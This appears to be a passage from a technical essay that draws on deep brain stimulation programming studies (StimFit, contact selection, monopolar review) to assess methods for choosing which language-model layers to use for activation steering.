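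StimFit's training data came from 31 patients in Cologne. Clinicians had tested 612 settings on them, one contact at a time, raising the amplitude in steps of 1 mA and recording both movement and side effects. StimFit divides the area around the subthalamic nucleus into 125,000 small cubes, fits statistical models to each cube, and combines their predictions.

The researchers first tested StimFit on held-back parts of the Cologne data. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.57, so the predictions explained about a third of the variation. They then tested it on 19 patients from Berlin, which brought the total to 50. Each Berlin patient had tried two settings, and StimFit explained 28% of the variation in how much the results differed between the two. The researchers could not test the side-effect predictions on this group because none of the settings caused lasting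 side effects.

To suggest a setting for a new patient, StimFit solves a constrained optimisation problem:

$$\max_a\ B(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(a) \le 0.20.$$

Here a is the list of currents through the eight contacts, B is the predicted improvement in movement, and P is the predicted probability of side effects. Even a fixed total current can be divided among eight contacts in about 26 billion ways in steps of 1%, too many for any program to try. StimFit therefore simulates 200 settings that use a single contact, discards any above the limit, and improves the best remaining setting by gradually shifting current between contacts.

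The clinician chooses the 20% limit. A lower limit would rule out more settings, often including some with a higher predicted benefit. Engineers would face the same trade-off if they searched for the strongest steering effect within a limit on damage, and they would need equally good predictions of both the effect and the damage.

### The StimFit trial

In *Automated deep brain stimulation programming based on electrode location*, Roediger, Dembek and colleagues (2022) tested StimFit on 35 people with Parkinson's disease at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The comparison was demanding because specialists had already refined these patients' settings over an average of 28 days of DBS-related treatment since surgery, and the settings had needed no changes for an average of more than six months.

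The patients stopped their medication overnight. The next day, a clinician scored their movement without stimulation and then with the two settings in random order, waiting about 45 minutes after each change. Neither the patient nor the clinician knew which setting was on. The table shows the main results. Percentages are improvements over no stimulation, and the patients gave the satisfaction ratings.

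| Measure | No stimulation | Standard care | StimFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor score (lower is better) | 47.3 | 24.7 | 26.3 |
| Slowness and stiffness | – | 46% | 43% |
| Tremor | – | 70% | 62% |
| Satisfaction, from 0 to 100 | – | 74 | 55 |

The 1.6-point difference in motor score was not statistically significant, but a small trial can easily miss a real difference, so this alone does not show that StimFit was as good as standard care. The researchers therefore ran a non-inferiority test, which StimFit would pass if the data ruled out its being 5 or more points worse than standard care. They chose this limit in advance, based on earlier work suggesting that smaller differences do not matter clinically.

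The calculation is short. The difference between the two settings varied from patient to patient with a standard deviation of 7.1 points, so the standard error of the mean was

$$\frac{7.1}{\sqrt{35}} = 1.2.$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 points better than standard care to 4.0 points worse. The whole interval is within the 5-point margin, so StimFit passed, but it would have failed with a 3-point margin.

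A non-inferiority result is weaker when its margin allows a larger loss. Standard care lowered the motor score by 22.6 points, so a loss of 5 points would be more than a fifth of the benefit. Roediger and colleagues criticise an earlier trial of image-guided programming for setting too generous a margin, under which image guidance counted as non-inferior to standard care even though it was significantly worse. An engineer who wants to show that a predicted layer is as good as the best tested one should set the margin before running the comparison and base it on how large a difference the model's users would notice.

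Six of the 35 patients (17%) had side effects as soon as the staff switched on the suggested setting. Two had muscle contractions, two had slurred speech and two had vertigo. The staff lowered the amplitude until these stopped, by 0.41 mA on average, before starting the comparison. The score of 26.3 therefore reflects StimFit's settings after the staff had corrected them for these six patients.

The 17% is weak evidence that the 20% limit worked as intended, because the amplitudes StimFit first suggested were all between 2.3 and 2.5 mA, while those clinicians had chosen varied much more. The researchers concluded that the position of the lead had little influence on the side-effect predictions and that this part of the model needs more work.

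The patients clearly preferred standard care, even though their motor scores were similar under both. Tremor probably explains this preference. StimFit can take tremor into account, but for this trial the researchers had set it to relieve only slowness and stiffness, so it did not optimise for a symptom that mattered to the patients. When the researchers later adjusted the satisfaction ratings for tremor, the difference disappeared.

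The trial lasted only a day for each patient, so it could not show whether StimFit saves time after surgery or works as well over months. Boston Scientific, which makes stimulators, states in *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* that image guidance cuts programming time by 56 to 75%. The company is running a prospective study of its own algorithm and also describes the suggested settings as a starting point for further testing.

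### Choosing contacts for the long term

Brandt and colleagues looked at how 28 patients were doing a year after surgery. The patients' clinicians had set the stimulators without seeing detailed images of the leads. Brandt and colleagues worked out which contacts each of five methods would have chosen. If a method is good, patients whose actual settings happened to resemble its choice should have improved more.

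To measure the resemblance, they used the Dice coefficient. For two activated volumes A and B it is

$$D = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|},$$

which is 0 if the volumes do not overlap and 1 if they are identical.

Only one method gave choices whose closeness to the real settings correlated significantly with how much patients had improved. An expert looked at the patient's own scan and lined up the top of the activated volume with the top of the subthalamic nucleus, toward the rear. Patients whose real settings were closer to this choice had improved more (correlation 0.36). A beginner with brief training made nearly the same choices as the expert. A slightly different rule, which let 10 to 25% of the volume extend above the nucleus, showed no significant correlation. Software that aimed for the sweet spot also showed no significant correlation, although the sweet spot came from the group's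 own earlier work.

The contact that had done best in the monopolar review, in which a clinician tests each contact in turn, did not pass either, with a correlation of 0.19. The study cannot establish that maps work better than testing, because no patient received settings from any of the maps, and with only 54 brain hemispheres, the gap between 0.36 and 0.19 could easily be chance. The low figure may also mean that a single early test is not enough. Brandt and colleagues cite another group in which the level that had done best in the review was still in use after 12 months in only 58% of cases.

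The study shows how much depends on the details of a rule. Both visual rules could be described as "stimulate the upper part of the nucleus", but only one was clearly linked to the results. When engineers report that "middle layers" work best for steering, their advice is about as precise as that description.

### Predictions from brain recordings

A scan can show where a contact is but not how the surrounding tissue behaves. The contacts can record electrical activity as well as deliver current, so researchers have tried to use recordings to choose which contact to stimulate through. In Parkinson's disease, they look mainly at the beta band (13 to 35 Hz). Strong beta activity in the subthalamic nucleus is associated with slowness and stiffness, and the contacts closest to the source of that activity are often the most effective.

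*From subthalamic local field potentials* (Muller, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 763 leads. Most of the studies compared the contact predicted from the recordings with the one clinicians had chosen. Predictions from beta activity alone beat chance, or correlated significantly with the clinical choice, in 94% of the results. Beating chance is a low standard, since a random guess among four contacts is right 25% of the time. Only 39% of the results exceeded twice the chance rate or showed a comparably strong correlation.

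Other single frequency bands beat chance in only 25% of the results. Predictions that combined several measures did better, and all of them met the higher threshold. In two retrospective studies, such combinations picked the right contact out of four 80% and 91% of the time. But only six results came from combined measures, and each used a different method or set of contacts. Muller and colleagues still treat the clinician's choice as the gold standard and see recordings as a way to narrow the search.

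Rassoulou and colleagues tried to predict the therapeutic window itself. The day after surgery, they recorded activity at each contact in 45 patients, along with its synchrony with activity elsewhere in the brain. Clinicians had tested different contacts up to different amplitudes, so the researchers divided each window by the range tested:

$$w = \frac{\text{side-effect threshold} - \text{effect threshold}}{\text{range of amplitudes tested}}.$$

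A contact that starts to help at 1 mA and causes side effects at 3 mA, tested over a range of 5.9 mA, has w = (3 − 1)/5.9, or about 0.34. If side effects start at a lower current than the benefit, w is negative.

The correlation between predicted and actual windows was 0.45 for leads left out of the training data. This figure is probably too high, because the training data usually still included the same patient's other lead. In eight new patients the correlation was 0.30, so the predictions explained only 9% of the variation.

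Even weak predictions helped decide which contacts to test first. When the researchers ranked the contacts on each lead by predicted window, the clinician's choice tended to come up sooner than in a random order. Adding each contact's distance from an anatomical sweet spot improved the predictions further, so recordings and anatomy seem to provide partly different information. Nobody has tested whether this ranking saves time with real patients, and the method needs a type of brain scanner that few hospitals have.

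### When patients rate the result

Most sweet spots come from clinicians' scores, but Peschke and colleagues made one from patients' ratings. They studied 15 people with essential tremor, a disorder that makes the hands shake during movement, who had leads in a part of the thalamus called the ventral intermediate nucleus. The patients tried 1,253 settings in all. Without knowing which setting was on, they rated its overall effect from 0 to 10 after 10 to 15 seconds.

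The patients' highest ratings clustered in the upper part of the nucleus, whereas several recent studies had placed the best site for suppressing tremor below it. The low-rated "sour spot" was toward the bottom and rear of the patients' map. Its centre was 7.7 mm from that of the sweet spot, which is about the length spanned by the contacts on a four-contact lead with narrow gaps. Average ratings were highest at low currents, from 0.5 to 1 mA. The researchers suggest that patients may notice unpleasant effects that a tremor examination misses.

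This study is small, and its evidence is stronger for where not to stimulate than for where to stimulate. When the researchers checked the map by leaving out one patient at a time, the sour spot was statistically significant but the sweet spot was not. They also report that the patients' favourite settings controlled tremor about as well as standard care. The average difference was 0.92 points, on a scale where the patients averaged 44.5 without stimulation, but the confidence interval ran from about 10 points in one direction to 12 in the other, so the result would have failed a non-inferiority test with any reasonable margin. Ratings made after a few seconds can also miss effects that take longer to appear.

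Still, the result fits the StimFit trial, in which patients' judgments also didn't match their motor scores. A sweet spot is the best site by a particular measure, and it may be somewhere else by a different measure.

### Using a map to choose what to test

This evidence supports using maps to shortlist sites, then making the final choice by testing them in the individual patient. Even a method that picks the clinician's contact 80% of the time would choose a different one for one lead in five. Its ranking is still useful for deciding which contact to test first.

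For steering, an engineer could rank a model's layers using published results from a related model or measurements of the model's own activations. The engineer would then try steering at each of the highest-ranked layers in the model people will use, and check the results against the whole written indication, including the behaviours to be preserved. The best layer for reducing sycophancy may not be the best if the model must also keep agreeing with true statements, just as StimFit's settings looked worse once tremor was counted.

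The length of the shortlist should depend on how accurate the ranking has been before. For example, if the top-ranked layer was the best in 60% of earlier cases, and the best layer was among the top three in 95%, then testing three layers would usually be enough, while testing only the first would often miss the best one. To get these figures, engineers need to test every layer in at least some models, including the layers that the map ranks last. If they can test every layer in the model they want to steer, they don't need a shortlist.

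## How well internal measurements predict the best layer to steer

Engineers usually shortlist layers by measuring the model's activations without steering and scoring each layer. Most of these scores measure how clearly a layer's activations reveal the behaviour, but the engineer wants to know where changing the activations will alter it. The best layers for these two purposes can be far apart.

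### Reading a behaviour and changing it

The standard tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the activations at one layer. A linear probe computes w·h + b and predicts that the behaviour is present when the result is positive. Its score at layer ℓ is its accuracy on N new examples,

$$\text{Acc}(\ell) = \frac{\text{number of correct predictions at layer } \ell}{N}.$$

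Researchers have commonly chosen which layers to steer by probe accuracy. For example, *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) ranks the layers by this score and intervenes at the highest-ranked ones.

An early warning came from research on editing facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether the layer that seems to hold a fact is the best one to edit. They located 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, by a method called causal tracing. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researchers then copy the original activations back in at one token and a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

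$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

If the probability rose to 0.5, for instance, the tracing effect there would be about 0.54.

They next used an editing method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one, changing the weights of one MLP at a time. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13). At most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

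Part of the explanation is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so tracing had little left to predict. But they also tried other editing methods and tasks, with more varied results, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. These results concern edits to weights, so they are only a reason to check whether the same is true of steering.

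*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) checked this in three models that accept text, sound and images. At every layer, the researchers measured how well a probe could recognise emotions, and used a separate classifier to judge how much an emotion vector changed the model's writing. The table gives the results, with layers numbered from 0.

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering | Correlation across layers |
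|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

In the Qwen model, a joy vector at layer 27 raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, the same as a random vector of equal size. Wang and colleagues describe steering in the middle layers as 26 times stronger, but that figure compares one layer with four layers steered together. Steering only layer 18, a middle layer, raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times as much as steering layer 27. The sevenfold figure is also rough, because with only 30 prompts the confidence intervals for both layers included zero.

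Layers where the probe did well tended to be somewhat better for steering, although the very best probe layer was a poor choice. Before the experiment, the researchers had decided that either of two results would count as a separation between reading and steering: a correlation below 0.30, or peaks at least five layers apart. All three models had peaks at least five layers apart, but none had a correlation below 0.30.

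One reason may be that a probe's accuracy often levels off, which makes the exact position of its peak almost arbitrary. In the Qwen model, the probe had already reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20, where steering worked best. Choosing the first layer with near-peak accuracy would have worked well there. The same rule would have failed on MiniCPM, where the probe peaked nine layers before the best layer to steer.

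### Why a readable layer may not respond

A layer may be too late in the network for steering to have much effect. Wang and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's output head, the final step that turns activations into word probabilities, to the activations at each layer. In Qwen, the word for the target emotion typically entered the 50 most likely words at layer 23. The next word was largely determined by layer 27, so steering there may have had little effect. Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a formula that combines probe accuracy with the number of layers remaining. Even with its two constants tuned separately for each model, the formula's prediction for MiniCPM was nine layers away from the best layer.

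Steering can also fail because the layer is too early or because later layers undo the change. *Stories in Space* (2026) chose layer 9 because linear probes for all its topics worked about as well there as anywhere, but steering at that layer alone did not change the model's behaviour. Probes detected the effect at layer 9, but it vanished within a few layers. Steering a range of layers carried the effect through to the output.

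In other cases the information is present in a form that the output head can't use. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used prompts with a one-word answer, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," followed by "Thursday". In Gemma-2-2B, a nonlinear probe could recover the right answer 91% of the time at layer 5. The logit lens found nothing until layer 18, and steering at the middle layer had no effect on these prompts.

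Billa therefore uses the logit lens itself to score each layer. The score is the share of prompts for which the output head, applied to that layer, already gives the correct next word. In Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation between this score and the effect of steering ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 across five kinds of prompt. Both quantities rise with depth, and controlling for depth reduced the overall correlation to 0.51. Still, for four of the five kinds, steering at the highest-scoring layer worked as well or nearly as well as steering at the best layer.

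This is the best evidence that a measurement made without steering can find a good layer. But the case is favourable, because the score and the outcome both depend on how the output head treats one particular word. Sycophancy, by contrast, shows in the content of a whole answer rather than in any single word.

### How other selectors score a layer

Several newer selectors use the contrasting pairs of examples from which engineers build the steering vector. At each layer, pair i gives a difference δᵢ between two activations, and the steering vector δ̄ is the average of the N differences.

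A method called LayerNavigator adds two quantities,

$$S = D + C, \qquad D = \frac{B}{B+W}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(\delta_i,\ \bar\delta).$$

B measures how far apart the two groups of examples are along the steering direction, and W measures how much the examples vary within each group. D is therefore close to 1 when the groups are cleanly separated. C is close to 1 when the individual differences point the same way as their average.

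Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, compare the differences with each other. They record the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer, which they call the prompt boundary. The alignment at a layer is the average cosine over all pairs of differences:

$$A = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\delta_i,\ \delta_j).$$

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, instead measure how widely the differences are spread. They treat each difference as a point and join all the points with the shortest possible set of straight lines, called a minimum spanning tree. The layer's score is the total length of the lines,

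$$L = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{tree}} \text{length}(e),$$

and they steer at the layer with the longest tree. Before measuring, they rescale each coordinate so that layers with large activations have no advantage.

These scores can disagree. Suppose, for example, that an engineer has four pairs of examples and two candidate layers, and leaves out the rescaling. At layer P the differences are (2, 0), (3, 0), (4, 0) and (5, 0). At layer Q they are (4, 3), (4, −3), (3, 4) and (3, −4). Both layers give the same steering vector, (3.5, 0).

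At layer P all the differences point the same way, so every cosine is 1 and the alignment is 1. At layer Q each difference has length 5, and the six cosines are 0.28, 0.96, 0, 0, 0.96 and −0.28. Their average is

$$A = \frac{0.28 + 0.96 + 0 + 0 + 0.96 - 0.28}{6} = 0.32.$$

For the tree, layer P needs three lines of length 1, so L = 3. At layer Q, two lines of length √2 join the neighbouring points and one of length 6 joins the two groups, so

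$$L = \sqrt{2} + \sqrt{2} + 6 \approx 8.8.$$

Alignment therefore favours layer P and tree length favours layer Q. The C in LayerNavigator also favours P, by 1 to 0.7.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that tree length and D can rank layers in opposite orders, but the proof does not establish which order is better for steering. As described earlier, Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the differences pointed the same way. That would favour layer P, which is some evidence against Nguyen and colleagues' ranking.

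One risk is that the score mostly reflects the gap between two groups of examples, as in layer Q, where a single line makes up 68% of the tree's length. Nguyen and colleagues found such groups in their own data, which consist of yes-or-no questions. The answer that fits the trait is "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the rest, and this alone splits the differences into two groups. They recommend checking how much of the tree's length comes from its longest line.

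### What the selectors achieved

Nguyen and colleagues compared the selectors on five models and six personality traits, such as conscientiousness. For each trait, they built the vectors from about 700 pairs and tested on 100 other questions. The table shows the average probability (in per cent) of the answer that fits the trait when they steered one layer. "Separability" means choosing the layer by D alone. The unit-length version of TopoSteer scales every difference to length one before building the tree.

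| Model | Unsteered | Random layer | Separability | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer, standard | TopoSteer, unit-length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

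Choosing the layer by separability did worse than choosing one at random on three of the five models. On Qwen-3B it scored 61.1%, below both a random layer (63.9%) and no steering (64.3%). A selector can therefore make results worse even when it measures a real property of the activations.

TopoSteer's results depend heavily on the version. Nguyen and colleagues also steered two and three layers, which gives 15 comparisons with LayerNavigator. The ten wins, one tie and four losses they report are for the unit-length version. The standard version won seven, tied one and lost seven.

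The largest gains, on Qwen-3B, came from the unit-length version, which beat LayerNavigator by 7.5 points with one layer and by 13.5 points with two or three. The standard version was 0.6 points ahead with one layer, but 3.3 points behind with two and 5.1 behind with three. On Llama-8B, however, the researchers quote a 2.2-point gain for one layer from the standard version and a gain for two layers from the unit-length version. An engineer has to choose one version before seeing the results, so picking the better one for each comparison overstates how well the method would work in use.

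Without Qwen-3B, the one-layer averages are 81.0% for LayerNavigator, 81.3% for standard TopoSteer and 81.1% for the unit-length version, so most of the apparent advantage comes from that one model. The coefficient was also fixed at 1 throughout, so some layers may have done badly only because that value was wrong for them.

Robertson and colleagues avoided this problem by searching over the layer and the coefficient together. In each trial, they steered the model with one combination and had another language model grade the answers. When they searched only the 15 layers with the highest alignment, they needed 39.8% fewer trials on average to come within 5% of the best result found.

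This result is hard to reconcile with TopoSteer's gains on Qwen-3B. When every difference is scaled to length one, good alignment means the points lie close together and the tree is short, so the two scores should tend to favour opposite layers. The yes-or-no format may explain the conflict, because it spreads the differences out for reasons unrelated to the trait, whereas Robertson and colleagues graded free-form answers. Nobody appears to have compared the two scores on the same task.

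### The best layer varies

Robertson and colleagues found that, within a single model, different concepts were best steered at different depths. Many evaluations use the same layer for every concept, so a low score may mean only that the layer was wrong for that concept. This could partly explain the low scores of mean-difference vectors on AxBench.

The best layer also varies between inputs. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) tried steering at every layer for each question in 13 multiple-choice sets. On average, a question's best layer was 3.8 layers from the best fixed layer in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, and 6.5 layers from it in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, which has 40. Steering each question at its own best layer increased the average response to steering by 55% in the Llama model and 86% in the Qwen model.

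These gains are an upper limit, because Gadgil and colleagues already knew how steering at each layer would affect the answer to each question. For practical use, they trained a small network to predict the best layer from the text of the prompt, and they report that it consistently did better than a fixed layer. But its training data came from steering at every layer on hundreds of questions per behaviour, so this method still requires steering tests.

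Sometimes two distant layers work about equally well. In *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, Wang and Koehn (2026) steered each of Gemma-3-12B's 48 layers separately to improve the model's reasoning in nine languages. Steering layer 6 raised accuracy by 13.9 percentage points, and steering layer 47, the last, raised it by 13.4. With 100 validation questions per language, that is a difference of four or five questions out of 900. Wang and Koehn used layer 47 because "the last layer" is an easy rule to apply to other models.

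Findings like this one are evidence against recommending any single depth. Based on three models, Wang and colleagues recommend steering about half to three quarters of the way through the network, but layers 6 and 47 are both outside that range. Steering at four layers they chose by the same approach had no clear effect on MiniCPM.

Engineers can also take a vector from one layer and apply it at another, because all layers add to the same residual stream. In their experiments on where vectors come from, Ye and colleagues searched separately over the source layer and the layer where the vector is applied. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used features from layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B but applied them at layer 33. The paper reports that this gave better outputs and made it easier to see the model correcting itself after steering, which was the behavior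 under study. It also acknowledges that choosing the layer after seeing results could bias the findings. This is weak evidence that layer 33 is better for steering in general, but it shows that engineers should not assume the source layer is the best place to intervene.

### Steering several layers

If steering one layer has too little effect, an engineer can steer several. Each added layer also increases the total dose, so when four layers do better than one, the engineer can't tell from that comparison whether the extra sites helped or only the larger dose did. Dividing the coefficient by √K when steering K layers reduces this problem. Nelwan and Wicaksono tried both this and the full coefficient.

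They also measured how much choosing the best combination of layers helps. For each question, they tried all 4,960 possible sets of three layers in a 32-layer model and compared the best set with the three layers that had the largest individual effects. Averaged over all the questions for each trait, those three layers were never more than about 2.6 points worse.

The vectors at neighbouring layers were very similar, with cosine similarities of up to 0.92, so also steering at a neighbouring layer often adds little. On Llama-3-8B, about a third of the best sets of three layers included one of the first few layers, where steering did almost nothing, so those sets were in effect sets of two.

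Results for emotion vectors were less consistent. Wang and colleagues tested 12 pairs of layers and found that eight pairs increased joy by more than the sum of the two separate effects. For sadness, six of the 12 pairs had less effect than the best single layer. Single-layer tests are therefore good for finding layers to combine, but the engineer still has to test the combination.

Steering more layers eventually damages the text. Nelwan and Wicaksono counted severe failures, in which the perplexity of the model's explanation (how improbable another language model rates the text) rose by more than 100. Nearly all occurred on one trait in Llama-3-8B, a desire to make allies. There were 30 with three layers, 261 with four and 624 with five. Nelwan and Wicaksono therefore built a rule that adds one layer at a time and stops when the benefit levels off or the output starts to break down. The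 rule used 2.6 layers on average in Llama-3-8B and 1.8 in the other model.

Steering one layer changes the activations at later ones, so scores from the unsteered model may no longer apply. Nguyen and colleagues tried recalculating the scores and vectors each time they added a layer to steer, with mixed results. For the unit-length version with three layers, recalculating raised Llama-8B from 84.7% to 85.7% but lowered Llama-3B from 77.4% to 73.1%.

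### Which tokens to read and which to steer

A site in a network is a combination of a layer and a token position. The position matters both when reading activations at some tokens to build the vector and when later adding the vector at some tokens of a new text.

For the first stage, Ye and colleagues tried six combinations of text and token, including the two compared earlier. The table gives the average share of steered answers that showed the behaviour and were still readable.

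| Text used to build the vector | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for the behaviour | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer alone | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The researchers' explanation is that a useful activation comes from the moment when the model is about to produce the behaviour. This is the case at the last token of the prompt, but by the last token of the answer the behaviour is already over. They tested this with texts that break off just before the target word, such as "Before bed, I like to settle down with my", where the missing word is "dog". The texts also included an instruction and worked examples. Vectors from the last token of these texts gave the best results on all three models.

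Robertson and colleagues found that vectors averaged over the answer steered better than vectors from the end of the prompt. They seem to disagree, but their models wrote each answer in response to a prompt that asked for the behaviour, which is closer to the "prompt and answer" row, where averaging also did well. They used the end of the prompt only to decide which layers to try, so the best activations for choosing a layer may not be the best for building the vector.

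For the second stage, the best layer depends on which tokens are steered. *Line of Sight* (2025) studied a model that answers questions about images, and added vectors only at the image tokens. The effect was greatest in the early layers and declined with depth. To explain this, the researchers set the image tokens' activations to zero at one layer at a time. This ruined the answers when done in the early layers, but made almost no difference to their coherence after layer 12. By then, the necessary information had apparently already passed from the image tokens to the rest of the network. A vector added at a late layer might still work at the answer tokens.

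Heyman and Vandeputte measured how much a steering prompt changed what each layer added to each token. In some layers, the prompt made almost no difference except at the first few tokens of the question. These layers alternated with layers where the prompt had more effect. In those more active layers, its strongest effects were at much the same tokens from one layer to the next. An engineer could use such a pattern to choose which tokens to test, but it was measured without steering any layer.

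### From a score to a test

A selector's score, like StimFit's suggested settings, can justify testing a layer but can't replace the test. A shortlist can still save a lot of work. Wang and colleagues generated 16,800 answers to test all 28 layers of the Qwen model with three emotions and two strengths, or 600 per layer. Testing five layers would have taken 3,000. But the five layers closest to the probe's peak were 23 to 27, all later than the layer where steering worked best. A better shortlist would combine the highest-scoring layers with a few at other depths. Including some randomly chosen layers would also show whether the selector is better than chance, since separability was not on Qwen-3B.

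When there is time for a full steering test, the time TopoSteer saves may not justify its lower average score. Nguyen and colleagues compared standard TopoSteer with Nelwan and Wicaksono's selector, which learns from steering tests and picks layers separately for each question. On the same five models, TopoSteer averaged 78.9% and took 8.4 minutes for all six traits, while the selector averaged 81.3% and took 15.9 minutes. The unit-length version of TopoSteer would have averaged about 81.5%, again because of Qwen-3B. On the other four models, it trailed the selector by an average of 1.6 points.

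The engineer should choose the selector, including its exact version, before seeing any steering results, and should test each shortlisted layer over a fair range of doses. The final figure must come from questions that were not used to choose the layer. Wang and Koehn's gain at layer 47 was 13.4 points on the questions they used to choose the coefficient and 11.3 points on new ones. A drop like this is likely whenever an engineer picks the best of many settings.

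## Testing each site at rising doses

Clinicians test the chosen contacts with a standard procedure called the monopolar review. They raise the amplitude at one contact at a time, note the amplitudes at which benefit and side effects start, and then compare the contacts. Engineers can easily apply most of this procedure to layers and coefficients, but comparing doses between layers is hard.

### The monopolar review

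Clinicians usually wait two to four weeks after surgery before programming the stimulator, because inserting the lead can relieve symptoms temporarily, even without current (Wagle Shukla, Zeilman and colleagues, 2017, *DBS Programming*). The patient also skips medication overnight, since the drugs could hide the effect of stimulation. The first session lasts 60 to 90 minutes.

1. The clinician checks the hardware by measuring the impedance (the resistance to the pulses) at every contact. A reading below 250 ohms suggests a short circuit. A very high reading, above 10,000 ohms on some devices, suggests a broken wire.
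2. The clinician sets the pulse width to 60 microseconds and the frequency to 130 Hz and leaves them there, so that only the amplitude changes.
3. With only one contact switched on, the clinician raises the amplitude in steps of 0.1 to 0.5 mA. The lowest amplitude that gives the required benefit is the effect threshold.
4. The clinician keeps raising the amplitude until a side effect appears and persists, or until it reaches 5 mA. This gives the side-effect threshold.
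5. The clinician repeats steps 3 and 4 at every other contact, then chooses one with a low effect threshold and a wide therapeutic window.

Without the hardware check, a contact with a broken wire would look like one in a useless place. The side effect has to persist because some side effects, especially tingling, often fade by themselves.

Some centres work in the opposite direction, raising the amplitude until a side effect persists, then lowering it to find the smallest dose that still gives the best relief. This probably requires a longer wait at each step, because symptoms take longer to return than to disappear.

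The thresholds vary a lot between patients. *Deep Brain Stimulation Programming for Movement Disorders* cites a study in which wrist stiffness improved at 0.7 to 1.7 mA and side effects began at 1.3 to 3.4 mA. These ranges overlap, so an amplitude of 1.5 mA would be too weak for some patients and too strong for others.

With windows this narrow, step size matters. Suppose a clinician uses steps of 0.5 mA, and a contact first helps at 1.5 mA and first causes side effects at 2.5 mA. The effect threshold is somewhere between 1.0 and 1.5 mA, and the side-effect threshold is between 2.0 and 2.5 mA. The window looks 1 mA wide, but its real width could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 mA. With steps of 0.1 mA, the real width would be between 0.9 and 1.1 mA.

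The two criteria in step 5 can also conflict. One contact may start to help at 1.0 mA and cause side effects at 2.0 mA, while another starts to help at 1.8 mA and causes side effects at 3.5 mA. The first has the lower effect threshold, but the second has the wider window. Wagle Shukla and colleagues choose the contact with the wider window.

### Why clinicians test rigidity first

The clinician usually checks for a benefit by bending and straightening the patient's wrist to feel its stiffness, called rigidity. Rigidity disappears within about 20 seconds of effective stimulation and returns within a minute after the current stops. It does not fluctuate by itself, as tremor does, or depend on the patient's effort or fatigue. *The Place of Local Field Potentials in Deep Brain Stimulation Programming* (Leung, Simpson and Thyagarajan, 2025) reports that muscle tone falls by about 70% within 20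 to 30 seconds.

A full review is possible because each setting can be tested quickly. Four contacts at eight amplitudes each make 32 settings, which take 16 minutes at 30 seconds per setting. If the clinician waited 45 minutes after each change, as in the StimFit trial, the same review would take 24 hours.

But a quick test of one sign misses a lot. Slowness of movement takes longer to respond than rigidity, and some patients have no rigidity to test. Dyskinesias often appear only hours after the session. *Deep Brain Stimulation Programming for Movement Disorders* therefore recommends choosing two or three tests that suit the patient's symptoms and using them throughout.

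The review also describes a patient who became depressed within five seconds when clinicians tested the lowest contact at 2.4 volts. That contact did not relieve the patient's Parkinson's symptoms and turned out to lie in the substantia nigra, below the intended target. Contacts higher up relieved the symptoms without affecting mood. A clinician who checked only the wrist would have recorded the lowest contact as ineffective and missed the more important fact that stimulating it caused depression.

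One side effect, however, can count in a contact's favor. Dyskinesia during early programming usually means that the contact is a good one, and clinicians manage the dyskinesia by raising the amplitude more slowly.

### Segmented leads and the CLOVER-DBS trial

Clinicians test leads with segmented contacts in two stages, because trying every segment at every level would take much longer. First, they switch on all three segments of each level together, so that the level acts like an ordinary ring, and find the best level. Then they test that level's three segments one by one. A single segment can have a wider window than the whole ring. Some patients respond to as little as 0.3 mA through one segment, so steps of 0.5 mA may be too coarse at this stage.

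The shortcut can miss a good site. If one segment of a ring causes side effects at a low amplitude, the whole ring will do badly in the first stage, and the clinician may never test the other two segments.

*CLOVER-DBS* (Wenzel, Roediger and colleagues, 2021) tested a program that does this search semi-automatically. A sensor on the patient's finger measured the speed or size of movements such as finger taps. The program began with three to six fixed settings, used the sensor's scores to predict how other settings would do, and suggested the next one to try. It searched along the lead first and then around it. A clinician checked every suggestion for side effects and lowered the amplitude if necessary. The sensor measured movement after at least 30 seconds. The search ended when new suggestions were very close to settings the patient had already tried.

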